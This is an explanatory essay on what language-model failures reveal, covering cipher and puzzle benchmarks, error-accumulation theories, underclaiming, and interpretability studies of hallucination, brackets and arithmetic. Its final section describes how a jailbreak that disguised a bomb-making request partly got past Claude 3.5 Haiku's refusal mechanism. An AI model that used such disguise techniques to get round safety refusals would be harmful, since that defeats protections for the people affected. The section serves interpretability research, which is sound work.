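In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) started from the fact that language models spend most of their training predicting the next word of internet text. They borrowed from cognitive science the idea that a system can be understood through the problems it developed to solve. For example, Clark's nutcracker, a bird, stores thousands of seeds each year, so one would expect it to remember places well, and it does better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, which rely less on stored seeds.

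The team predicted that three things would affect a model's accuracy, even on tasks where they should make no difference:

- how common the task is in internet text
- how probable the right answer is as a piece of text
- how probable the input is as a piece of text, though this should matter less than the answer

One of their tests used a simple cipher called rot-13, which moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!" Decoding a message means moving each letter back, whatever the message says. But GPT-4 correctly decoded 51% of messages that were ordinary sentences and only 13% of those that were improbable strings of words. The team made the improbable messages by replacing some words in the ordinary ones with unlikely words of the same length, then shuffling the word order, so that "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are their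 jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

To see why the answer's probability might matter, suppose a model has to choose the most probable message given the coded text. By Bayes' rule,

P(message | code) ∝ P(code | message) · P(message).

Only one message fits a given code, so a model that has learned the cipher perfectly gives every other message zero probability, however common it is as text. A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly gives other messages some probability. Suppose it scores the right message as fitting the code 20 times better than some rival (these numbers are invented). If the rival is five times as common a piece of text, the model still favors the right message by 4 to 1. If the rival is 100 times as common, the model favors the rival by 5 to 1. The same partial learning of the cipher therefore produces right answers for ordinary sentences and wrong ones for strange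 sentences. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good next-word predictor should behave somewhat as if it did this calculation, not that models do it.

Some of the wrong answers look like what this would produce. When the message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in an unusual cipher, GPT-4 answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet," which is fluent English with little connection to the code.

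The frequency of the task mattered even more. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on pairs of tasks that seem about equally hard.

| Task | First version | Accuracy | Second version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher | Letters moved by 1 | 82% | Letters moved by 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
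| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Sort numbers | Ascending order | 82% | Descending order | 80% |

In the first four rows, the first version is much more common in internet text. (Multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32 converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.) GPT-4 also decoded messages with letters shifted by three, as in Julius Caesar's cipher, 76% of the time. Someone who can shift letters by one and by three can shift them by two, so GPT-4 wasn't reliably applying a general method, at least when it had to answer straight away.

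### Why the right answers mattered

On its own, the 13% would suggest only that GPT-4 was bad at ciphers. Compared with the 51%, it is evidence about next-word prediction, because both groups of messages used the same cipher. The last row of the table also provides a useful comparison. Ascending and descending order are about equally common in text, so the team's theory predicts similar accuracy on both, and GPT-4 did similarly well on both. If the model always had difficulty reversing a familiar order, it should have done worse on descending numbers.

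Another success counted against the rival explanation that GPT-4 failed at ciphers because it didn't know how words were spelled. That explanation was plausible because language models process text in pieces that often contain several letters. But when the team asked GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words, it got 99.9% right.

Still, the researchers needed some failures. If a model gets everything right, its accuracy can't vary with the probability of the answer or anything else. So they chose tasks they expected to be difficult and compared the easier cases with the harder ones.

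Some results did not fit the theory neatly. Rot-13 was by far the most common cipher in the sample of internet text the team examined, but GPT-4 did better when letters were shifted by 1 or 3, though its training data may have differed from the sample. The effect of the input's probability was also small and appeared in only one of the two models on the cipher task. The theory predicted a weaker effect there, so this result is only slight evidence against it, but such an imprecise prediction is also easy to satisfy.

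### Correct answers that took more work

Later models learned to reason at length before answering, which might have weakened the influence of next-word prediction. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. Its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable.

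The gap between common and rare tasks almost disappeared, partly because both were too easy for o1-preview. When the team made the sorting task harder by using only words that begin with "i", the model again did better at sorting into alphabetical order than into reverse order.

They found another sign in the correct answers. On acronyms, o1-preview scored 100% with first letters and 99.9% with second letters, so its accuracy showed virtually no difference. But it wrote far more reasoning for the second letters. The rare task was still harder for the model, and someone could discover this without seeing it fail, as long as they measured how much it wrote. (The length of its reasoning was not a perfect guide, since three other pairs of tasks showed almost no difference in length.)

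Much more capable models have since replaced o1-preview, so its scores are weak evidence of how large the effect is now. The general idea may have held up better than the particular failures. Anyone who concluded in 2023 that language models can't form acronyms from second letters would have been wrong within about a year.

McCoy and colleagues had avoided that conclusion. They claimed that some tasks are harder than others for language models, not that models can't do them. Simple prompts were enough to test this, because comparing two tasks only requires asking about both in the same way. They would have needed to show that a model fails however it is prompted to conclude that it can't do a task.

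### Puzzles that models stopped solving

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple drew a much broader conclusion from failures on puzzles. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size.

The best known of the four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi. The player moves a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, from one of three pegs to another, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disk roughly doubles the minimum. In another puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two involve swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

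The models did well on small puzzles, but accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but the models began to fail at around eight, which takes 255. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models began to write less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. They still failed at about the same size when the prompt included a method for solving the puzzle.

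Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, went further, arguing that nobody is going to "solve physics" with systems that can't manage an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi. *Beware General Claims about Generalizable Reasoning*, on the Alignment Forum, objected to conclusions this broad.

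### Impossible crossings and long answers

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the river puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three people. Apple's researchers had given models such puzzles and scored the models zero on them. Even a perfect reasoner would have scored zero, so these results were not failures of reasoning.

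Lawsen also argued that the longest Tower of Hanoi solutions might not fit in an answer. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model limited to 64,000 tokens can list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. That limit can't directly explain the collapse at eight disks, where a full list takes only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen responded that models may misjudge how much room they have, or choose not to write out such a long list. At least one model had stopped early, explaining, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

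To avoid the length problem, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, though Lawsen acknowledged running too few trials for firm statistics. But this success is as ambiguous as the failures it was meant to explain. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common, so the models had probably seen many in training and may not have worked out the solution themselves.

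When Apple's researchers revised their paper, they dropped the river puzzles with six or more pairs and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, and answered several objections. Their best answer was that in the eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, a typical first wrong move came around move 40 of 255. A model that was only saving space would list correct moves and then stop, so saving space doesn't explain an illegal move that early. They also noted that models mostly failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

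Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on both puzzles. When they used only river puzzles that had solutions, the model solved some with as many as 100 pairs. Those puzzles had a boat for four people, which makes even very large ones easy. The hardest had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. Adding pairs made the puzzle longer but not necessarily harder, so a chart of accuracy against the number of pairs would be a poor guide to the limits of a model's reasoning.

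The Tower of Hanoi results held up better. The team asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time and started each new request from the current position, so no single answer had to be long. It still had trouble at around eight disks. They ran only ten trials of each size, but that is enough to make it unlikely that answer length was the whole problem.

### Bad reasoning or small errors

Models did collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, but the cause was still unclear. A sudden fall in accuracy suggests that something in the model fails at a certain level of difficulty, but small errors can also accumulate and cause such a fall without any change in the model.

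Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a version of the second explanation. At each step of a long, repetitive task, a model should attend to a few relevant pieces of text and ignore the rest. If it attends slightly to the wrong pieces, the errors add up over a long text until they push the model into choosing a wrong token. The formula they derive has two adjustable numbers. One is r, a rate of internal error, and the other is q, roughly the number of different directions in which the model can go wrong. If q is 2, the formula simplifies to

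accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. Suppose r is 0.0001. A task of 50 moves then has an accuracy of 98%, 100 moves 63%, 200 moves 22% and 400 moves 6%. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves in the Tower of Hanoi, so three more disks would be enough to take a model from near-perfect to near-hopeless, with exactly the same rate of internal error throughout.

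They tested the formula on eight tasks with three models, using about 200,000 prompts. In their Tower of Hanoi test, the prompt gave a simple rule for finding the next move, and they scrambled the labels on the disks so that a memorised solution wouldn't work. Accuracy collapsed much as it had in Apple's experiments, and the formula fitted the collapse.

Both teams gave models a method and watched them fail anyway, but they drew opposite conclusions. Shojaee and colleagues thought that following a method should be much easier than finding one, so they took the failures to show a limitation in carrying out logical steps. Raju and Netrapalli concluded that the failures couldn't be failures of reasoning, because they thought a model with a method no longer needs to reason. The teams disagree partly about whether carrying out a long procedure accurately counts as reasoning, and more failures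 of the same kind won't settle that question.

The good fit is only moderate evidence for accumulated errors, because a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many smooth declines. Stronger evidence comes from ordinary addition, where Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was erratic and the formula didn't fit at all. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model was using different methods for numbers of different lengths. When they made it follow one fixed procedure, its accuracy matched the formula.

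If models lose accuracy by attending to the wrong digits, labelling each digit with its place should help. To test this, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, which attaches a different power of x to each digit. Flash then did better than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

Apple's researchers ran DeepSeek-R1 with the randomness in its choice of words switched off, and its performance still collapsed. It solved 18.2% of eight-disk puzzles with randomness and none without it. This makes one kind of accidental error, an unlucky choice of words, an unlikely cause of the collapse. But it doesn't count against Raju and Netrapalli's explanation, because the errors they describe arise inside the network before it chooses a word.

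### Failing and being unable

Even a complete collapse is weak evidence of what a kind of system can't do. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that made no mistakes in a Tower of Hanoi task of more than a million moves, about what 20 disks require. This is consistent with Apple's results, since a single model writing out a solution still makes errors. But it shows that those errors don't limit everything one can build from such models.

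Access to tools can make a similar difference. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested two frontier models on problems that require long chains of steps. Without tools, one model solved one of 100 problems at the greatest depth and the other solved none. When the models could write and run code, accuracy on deep problems rose to as much as 88%. Shojaee and colleagues had deliberately excluded tools, comparing them to software that does a student's integrals in an exam. Excluding them is sensible when studying how a model reasons unaided, but not when forecasting what an AI system will be able to do.

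Models may still have this weakness when they work unaided. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine puzzles. It argues that models collapse on the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for them to keep track of the puzzle's state. That may well be true of trained models working in a particular way, but it doesn't imply that no language model could ever do better.

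People often blame a model's mistakes at counting letters on the software that cuts words into tokens, since the model never receives the letters separately. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) argues that this may make counting harder to learn but doesn't make it impossible. If the software cuts "strawberry" into "straw" and "berry", the first piece contains one r and the second contains two, which add up to the right answer of three. There are finitely many tokens, so a network could in principle store how many of each letter every token contains and add up the numbers.

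Boman's argument doesn't tell us whether any particular model stores such a table, and the paper proposes experiments but reports none. One could spell out a word correctly before the model answers, then repeat the test with a mistake in the spelling. If accuracy rises in the first case and falls in the second, the model is using the spelled-out letters. Even then, a change that reduces errors shows only that the errors depend on what was changed, not that it was their only cause. The same caution applies to the tools and to Raju and Netrapalli's labelled digits.

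People can also draw wrong conclusions from successes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) recounts how, soon after the Apple paper, reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which was hard to reconcile with the idea that their reasoning was an illusion. But researchers at the Santa Fe Institute then found that such models could use superficial shortcuts to do very well on visual puzzles designed to test reasoning.

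### Making systems sound worse than they are

**Underclaiming** means describing a system as less able than the evidence shows. The term comes from *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2022), which argues that language technology researchers often play down the field's successes, frequently in response to hype, and so make false or misleading claims about its limits.

People sometimes draw the wrong conclusion by citing old failures as if they were current. Bowman's examples include a 2017 experiment by Jia and Liang, who inserted distracting sentences into the passages of a reading test and found that the systems of the day gave many more wrong answers. Later papers cited the result as evidence of what language systems can't do, even though newer systems handled the distractions better. The experiment was sound, but its result applied only to the systems tested. It would be similarly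 misleading to cite today GPT-4's 2% score on an unusual cipher as a fact about language models.

Bowman thinks that understating what AI can do backfires, even though it might make people less eager to use AI where it could cause harm. If researchers say that systems don't work and people can see that they do, the researchers lose credibility and have less influence when they warn about real problems, such as bias in software that moderates content or screens job applications. Underclaiming also leaves society less prepared for the effects of more powerful systems. And a field that accepts claims without good evidence is not doing science well, whether they overstate or understate what AI can do.

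One reader agreed with Bowman's criticism of particular papers but doubted that they were written to counter hype. A 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues, for instance, cited Jia and Liang's result to show a problem that its own method was meant to solve. It seems more likely that the citation was meant to show that the method was needed than to lower expectations of AI. If that motive is common, underclaiming won't end when hype does, because researchers will still have a reason to describe existing systems as worse than they are whenever they have a new one to offer.

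Some researchers build tests adversarially, by collecting questions that current models get wrong. Bowman and Dahl (2021) object that this guarantees low scores while obscuring the abilities the test is supposed to measure. If you collect only questions that a model fails, its score of zero results from how you chose them. You can still study the questions to find out what the mistakes have in common, but you can't use the score to estimate how often the model fails in general.

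### A test made from earlier mistakes

Google researchers used a milder version of this method for a test they released in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests how reliably models answer questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model is shown a picture of coffee mugs and must count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

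They wrote an initial set of questions and asked five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each question four times. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and the mistake seemed absurd for such a capable system. From the remaining questions, they built groups of four closely related ones, 544 in all.

The five best of the 18 models they then tested answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to get every question in a related group right over repeated attempts, the same five averaged 86%. Much of that drop comes from requiring several correct answers at once. A model with an independent 97% chance of being right each time will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The 86% is the more relevant number for anyone who needs a system to work every time, but it isn't evidence of an additional weakness.

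All five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so their mistakes did not show that a whole type of question was beyond them. Kelly and colleagues contrast such mistakes with AI's recent achievements in mathematics, including computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Anyone who judged these models' mathematical ability by their mistakes in counting mugs would be badly wrong.

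Choosing questions by past mistakes probably makes these scores lower than they would be on easy questions in general. Imagine 1,000 easy questions (the numbers are invented). The five models used to choose the questions all fail the same 20 every time, and each slips at random on 1% of attempts at the other 980. Each would score 97% on the full set. Keeping only the questions that some model got wrong leaves those 20, plus about 178 on which at least one model slipped at least once. Each model would score only about 89% on these 198 questions.

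The filter also affects comparisons between models. The test can include questions that expose a weakness unique to one of the five. But if a model outside the five has an unusual weakness, the filter may remove every question that would have exposed it, because all five answer those questions correctly.

But the same filter makes real weaknesses easier to find. In the example, the questions that the models always fail make up 2% of the original set and 10% of the filtered one. Repeated attempts can then separate them from the random slips. Google is continuing the search in public. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company is offering $50,000 in prizes to people who find more tasks that the best models fail.

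The clearest weakness so far is in vision, which accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. That share depends partly on how many questions involved pictures, so it doesn't by itself show that models are worse at seeing than at reading. A better clue is that letting models reason for longer helped much less with visual questions than with text and symbols. One would expect this if models often misperceive the picture, because further reasoning would start from the same mistake.

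## Invented facts, wrong sums and unbalanced brackets traced inside models

A model can give a wrong answer because it has no way of finding the right one, or because something else inside it overrides a method that works. The output alone may not show which happened, so researchers have tried to find out by tracing particular mistakes through a model's internal activity.

### Why Claude usually declines to guess

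Language models sometimes invent facts, which researchers call hallucination. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, and also covers a jailbreak and several correct answers. When the team gave Haiku the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". Training a model to predict text encourages such guesses, because sentences like this usually end with a sport. But when a user in a chat asked which sport Batkin plays, Haiku apologised and said it could find no record of him. The team therefore looked for what normally prevents an invented answer.

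The attribution graph for the apology contained a group of "can't answer" features. Features that respond to almost any chat activated this group, so Haiku seems to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names also pushed towards declining. Other features pushed towards naming a sport, but not strongly enough to change the response.

When asked about Michael Jordan, Haiku correctly answered "basketball". The "can't answer" features were weak or inactive this time. Features for Jordan activated others that the team labelled "known entity" and "known answer", and these suppressed the default refusal.

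The error came when Haiku was asked to name an academic paper by a particular researcher. It declined to name one by Josh Batson, a member of the team. For Andrej Karpathy, a much better-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. The team suspected that recognising Karpathy's name had suppressed Haiku's refusal, even though it didn't know an answer. Several of the "known" features were indeed active, though less than for Jordan.

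The team then changed the activity of these features.

| Question | Usual response | Change to the "known" features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, once chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | Basketball | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthened | An invented answer |
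| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | A paper by other people | Weakened a lot | Declines |

A correct refusal and a correct answer were enough to suggest this mechanism, and the error then tested it. Haiku recognised Jordan's name and could give his sport, but could do neither for Batkin, so only the error about Karpathy separated recognising a name from being able to answer the question. A correct refusal to answer an obscure question about Karpathy might have done the same, because researchers could then have looked for what kept the refusal in place despite the familiar name.

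Strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, although those features seemed to support its refusal to answer about Batkin. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They chose their examples from the roughly one quarter of prompts on which their method gave satisfying insight, so we can't use the Karpathy graph to estimate how many invented answers arise in this way.

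### Familiar names in other models

Broader evidence suggests that familiar names lead to a distinct kind of error. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) put 12,293 factual questions to Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. For each wrong answer, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as driven by an association with the name. A typical example would be completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago".

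Llama made 1,406 errors of this kind and 7,381 others. These associated errors made up about 29% of its errors on the most popular subjects, but only about 1% on the least popular. They were also much harder to detect from the model's internal activity. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random error above a random correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama, existing detectors scored 0.86 to 0.93 on the other errors and 0.48 to 0.69 on the associated ones. Training a model to decline to answer rather than make an error worked 82% of the time for the other errors, but 33% for the associated ones.

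Associated errors resemble correct answers partly because the team selected errors that depended heavily on the subject's name. The poor results of the detectors and the training are more independent evidence, and they suggest that a model's activity shows whether it is using something it learned about the subject, not whether its answer is true.

Researchers have found signals for familiar and unfamiliar names in several other models, but have had less success using them to control the answers. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) used questions about real and invented subjects, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A probe on Gemma 2-2B-it separated the two groups perfectly. One feature was active for 88% of the invented subjects and none of the real ones, yet making it up to 50 times stronger produced no more refusals. Pushing the model's activity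 along the direction that best separated the two groups made the model invent more.

A different direction, based on the words that typically begin a refusal, had more influence on the answers. It was almost at right angles to the directions that detected invented subjects. When the team rotated one of the detection directions 15 degrees towards the refusal direction, Gemma declined to answer 73% and 60% of the questions in two new sets about invented subjects, but only 1.8% of the questions about real subjects.

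Vicentino, in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, found a similar signal in the larger Qwen3.6-27B, and again changing the single best feature had no effect on refusals. Removing 200 features had a far larger effect than removing 200 at random, but it made the model less accurate. Correct answers about known subjects fell from 8% to 0%, and incorrect ones rose from 62% to 77%. A large effect can show that the features matter without showing that they do what their labels suggest.

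*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, repeated the Batkin experiment on a version of Gemma without chat training. Doubling the activity of 4,697 features specific to the Jordan prompt raised the probability of "basketball" for Batkin from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the most probable sport. This supports Anthropic's explanation less than it appears to, because this version of Gemma had no default refusal to turn off and may simply have received information about Jordan. Haiku, by contrast, named seemingly random sports once its refusal was gone. Removing the Jordan features from the Jordan prompt also did about as much damage as removing the same number of randomly chosen features.

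Many models seem able to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the evidence that recognizing a name switches off a default refusal comes mainly from Haiku. The other models may combine the same information differently, or the tools may have missed the relevant features.

### Brackets and competing votes

In computer code, every opening bracket needs a closing one. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven models could supply the right number of closing brackets. The largest model had about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The prompts contained lines such as `print(str(str(454`, which needs three closing brackets. Each model had to choose among four separate tokens, for one, two, three and four closing brackets. All seven did almost perfectly when the line needed one or two.

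| Model | Accuracy with three brackets | Accuracy with four |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 49% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 93% | 0% |
| GPT-2 Large | 88% | 0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 0% | 0% |
| Llama2-7b | 100% | 1% |
| CodeLlama-7b | 98% | 87% |
| Pythia-6.9b | 100% | 83% |

The team treated a token's final score as a sum of contributions from many parts of the network. Some are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and others are neurons. For each part, the team calculated which of the four tokens its contribution favoured. Some parts contributed more to the scores than others.

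Most of the accurate parts were accurate for only one number of brackets. That is not very impressive, since a head that always promotes four brackets is right whenever four is the answer. The team therefore called a part "sound" only if it was at least 70% accurate for more than one number. One head in CodeLlama was almost always right for all four numbers, and did better than the whole model. But a typical part raised the scores of wrong tokens along with the right one. For instance, one neuron in CodeLlama couldn't promote four brackets without also promoting three.

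Suppose the right answer is four brackets and the wrong one is three (the scores here are invented). The model's sound parts give four brackets 3 points and three brackets 1 point, while its faulty parts give four brackets 1 point and three brackets 4 points. The wrong answer wins by 5 to 4, although the sound parts give the right one more points. If the sound parts' contributions are doubled, the right answer wins by 7 to 6.

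Rai and colleagues repaired the models in much the same way. They ranked the heads by how many different bracket counts they handled and how reliably they promoted the right token, then multiplied the contributions of the best ones by 1.1 to 2. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0% to about 100% with both three and four brackets. Boosting up to 60 did the same for the other models, except that GPT-2 Small still failed with four. The team couldn't explain this exception, because boosting worked on GPT-2 Medium, which had just as few heads that were accurate for four brackets and whose heads were about as noisy.

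The team applied the same boosts whatever the number of brackets, and the models stayed almost perfect with one and two. Simply pushing the models towards longer answers would have ruined those cases, so the repair is good evidence that the models already contained most of what they needed. It is weaker evidence that their parts divide neatly into sound and faulty. Only four heads in GPT-2 XL met the team's standard for soundness, so at least six of the ten boosted heads didn't. In Pythia, boosting either of two sets of four heads, with no heads in common, repaired the errors, so a successful repair doesn't identify a single mechanism. The prompts also followed one template, which the team says may exaggerate the benefit.

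The team could sometimes repair the errors without studying them. It also tried an established method that finds important heads from prompts the model gets right. GPT-2 XL failed every prompt with three or four brackets, so the method could use only prompts with one or two. Boosting the heads it found still improved GPT-2 XL's accuracy on prompts with four. The method failed in the smaller GPT-2 models, probably because it also selects heads that do intermediate work. When the team boosted five of those heads in GPT-2 Medium along with the ten good ones, accuracy fell from about 100% to 4%.

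### The right sum behind a wrong answer

The bracket experiments found parts of models that favoured the right answer. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) tested whether they could read the right answer from a model's activity when it gave a wrong one. They had Gemma 2 2B add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals under 1,000. Nearly every mistake involved the first digit of the answer, so they trained one set of probes to predict the first digit the model would write and another to predict the correct one. Both sets were right more than 90% of the time in the later layers.

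The second result could mean that the correct digit was in the model's activity, or that the probe had learned to add. To check, the team trained probes at an early layer. These could mostly read the two original numbers but couldn't predict the sum well, so having access to the numbers wasn't enough for a probe to add them. Sun and colleagues still don't claim that the model holds a clean copy of the right answer. They think the probes probably refine partial, noisy information. A probe might also learn which kinds of sum Gemma tends to get wrong and adjust for them, because the training data contained many more errors than usual.

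If the two probes disagree, the model is probably making a mistake. The best error detectors were more than 90% accurate on a set in which half of Gemma's answers were wrong, but on ordinary sums Gemma made mistakes only about 1% of the time. In 10,000 ordinary sums, a detector that was right 95% of the time about both correct and incorrect answers would flag about 99 of the 104 errors and 495 correct answers, so only one flag in six would be a real error.

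Detecting the errors was also easier than fixing them. Detectors trained on plain sums were about 85% accurate on word problems, and in one test they flagged 178 real errors and wrongly flagged 22 correct steps. When the team told Gemma that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked it to try again, it corrected only 11.8% of the errors and left all the correct steps unchanged.

### How much of the knowledge is hidden

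The right answer may also be visible without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* examined this in the small model that answered YES to all 1,200 questions about whether a conclusion followed. The model gives YES and NO a score each, and the difference between them is the margin:

m = score(YES) − score(NO).

The model answers YES when the margin, its score for YES minus its score for the other word, is above zero. Every margin was above zero, so it always answered YES. But the margins were usually larger for valid conclusions, and they separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 for a probe. The scores therefore contained most of the information needed to tell the two apart, but the model's threshold of zero was too low.

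Changing the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose a new threshold using 29 of the 30 argument structures in the test, applied it to the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Putting four solved examples in the prompt worked about as well. The examples shifted the margins to centre on zero but mostly preserved their order.

The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 in this model to 0.008 in a related one with 8 billion parameters. Some advantage remained, and on 82 questions that a mid-sized model got wrong, a probe was right 63% of the time. The probes also relied partly on something other than logical reasoning. Without the premises, a probe could still reach an AUC of 0.82, presumably because many of the invalid conclusions sounded less plausible.

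The same work found that probes can be unnecessary when models write longer answers. Ten features of the visible text, such as length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. A similar comparison would be useful for sums. If Gemma usually gave the right digit its second-highest score, researchers could find that digit without looking inside the model.

### What an overruled mechanism shows

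When a model has a correct mechanism but other parts override it, the error is evidence about how the model combines its parts. It doesn't show that the model lacks the ability, so GPT-2 XL's 0% would have been a poor basis for saying that it couldn't match three brackets. Such an error also isn't good evidence of a learned objective. Haiku could have made its false claim about Karpathy without aiming to mislead, because a familiar name that weakens a refusal would be enough to produce it.

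But the error alone can't show that a correct mechanism is there. The model that always said YES in the logic test also did so when asked whether a series of moves on a grid ended at a given point. With four to six moves, neither the margins nor a probe did much better than chance (AUCs of 0.54 and 0.58), so there was little sign that the model had worked out the answer, and moving the threshold would barely have helped.

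Some errors may also become established before a model learns a better rule. In *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026) trained a small model on 100 million words and tested it on 67 kinds of grammatical contrast. In 24 of them, the model favoured the ungrammatical sentences early in training and still did so at the end. Some of these preferences may come from common word pairs, and others from badly matched test sentences. Manna and colleagues measured the probability the model gave each sentence, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned the right rule and overridden it or had never learned it.

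Mechanisms also compete when a model answers correctly. When Haiku correctly declined to name Batkin's sport, the features promoting an answer were active too, and researchers could see that they were outweighed without waiting for a mistake.

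## A jailbreak that worked and one that did not

Haiku refuses harmful requests through a different mechanism from the one behind its default of saying it can't answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced that mechanism, along with a jailbreak that partly bypassed it. A month later, two of them published a follow-up on an attack that Haiku had refused, which turned out to be more surprising than the jailbreak.

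### How Haiku refuses a plain request

When a user plainly asked how to make a bomb, features for bombs combined with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activated features for requests about dangerous weapons, and then features for harmful requests in general. The general features promoted the word "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

The team's tool also estimates how features influence each other across all prompts, so they could work backwards from a general harmful-request feature to the features that tend to activate it. They found features for particular harms, such as hidden back doors in software. These were active mostly in the kind of ordinary text a model first learns from, while the general features were active mostly in chats where someone asked for something harmful. When the team trained the tool on ordinary text alone, they found very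 few refusal features. They suspect that Haiku first learned about many separate harms, and that later training connected them to a general idea of a harmful request.

Haiku can also refuse a request in which no single word is alarming. It will write an advertisement for bleach or for ammonia, but not one for cleaning with both, because together they produce a toxic gas.

The team then drew graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and found several dozen features that repeatedly influenced refusals. These features fell loosely into several groups that pushed the model's activity in different directions, so refusal looked more complicated than a single yes-or-no switch.

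### The attack that partly worked

The jailbreak was a request for bomb-making instructions with the subject disguised. Haiku worked out the disguised word, wrote it down, gave one sentence of general information, and then declined to go into detail.

The graph suggests that Haiku began to reply before it had identified what was being requested. Separate processes each contributed part of the word, and nothing inside the model combined the parts until the word was in the reply, so Haiku had nothing to refuse before then.

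It is less obvious why Haiku didn't refuse immediately afterwards. Two features related to harmful requests were active by then, but only at about 30% and 10% of their strength on the plain request. The team hypothesized that Haiku had represented the subject as a bomb, but not the user's wish to make one. To test this, they activated a "make a bomb" feature at that point, and doing so could cause an immediate refusal. Activating features for bombs in general raised the chance of a refusal from almost nothing to 6% at most. The contrast supports the hypothesis, although the "make a bomb" feature had to be ten times as active as it later became without intervention.

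Once Haiku had written that it was going to explain how to make a bomb, the missing features did become active, at roughly 80% of their usual strength. But it had already started a sentence, and the chance that it would break off and refuse at that point was only about 5%. One word later, about 30% of continuations still avoided giving any instructions. After the next word, Haiku almost always finished the clause or sentence before refusing. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) attributes this partly to a tension between grammatical coherence and safety mechanisms.

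The graph leaves out part of how the refusal finally began. When the team switched off the features that mark a new sentence, Haiku still refused if they held its attention to earlier words fixed, but went on complying if they let that attention adjust. Attribution graphs treat attention as fixed, so they can't explain this difference.

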